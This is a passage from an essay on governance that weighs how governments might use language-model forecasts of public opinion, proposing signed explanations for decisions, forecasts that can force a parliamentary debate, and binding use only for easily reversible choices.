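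Responsibility for a bad decision can also become unclear. The minister can blame the forecast, the builder can say the forecast was only advice, and both can blame the language model. To prevent this, the minister should have to publish the forecast with a signed explanation of why the government followed or rejected it. This would take little work, although ministers could still write explanations after making up their minds.

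Another useful middle course is to let a forecast force a government to consider a policy, but not to adopt it. For example, if every defensible specification showed large support for a policy that parliament had refused to discuss, parliament would have to debate it and hold a recorded vote. A wrong forecast would then waste some of parliament's time without changing the law. Organized groups might try to manipulate forecasts to get their issues debated. Frequent debates on policies that later surveys show to be unpopular would be a sign that they were succeeding.

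Binding forecasts are easier to defend for small decisions that a government or company can quickly reverse, such as Leike's questions about how a chatbot should answer. A person who dislikes the answer can complain, and the company can change it the next day. The invented reproductive technology is different, because children may be born if the government permits it, and some couples may lose their only chance to have a child if the government bans it.
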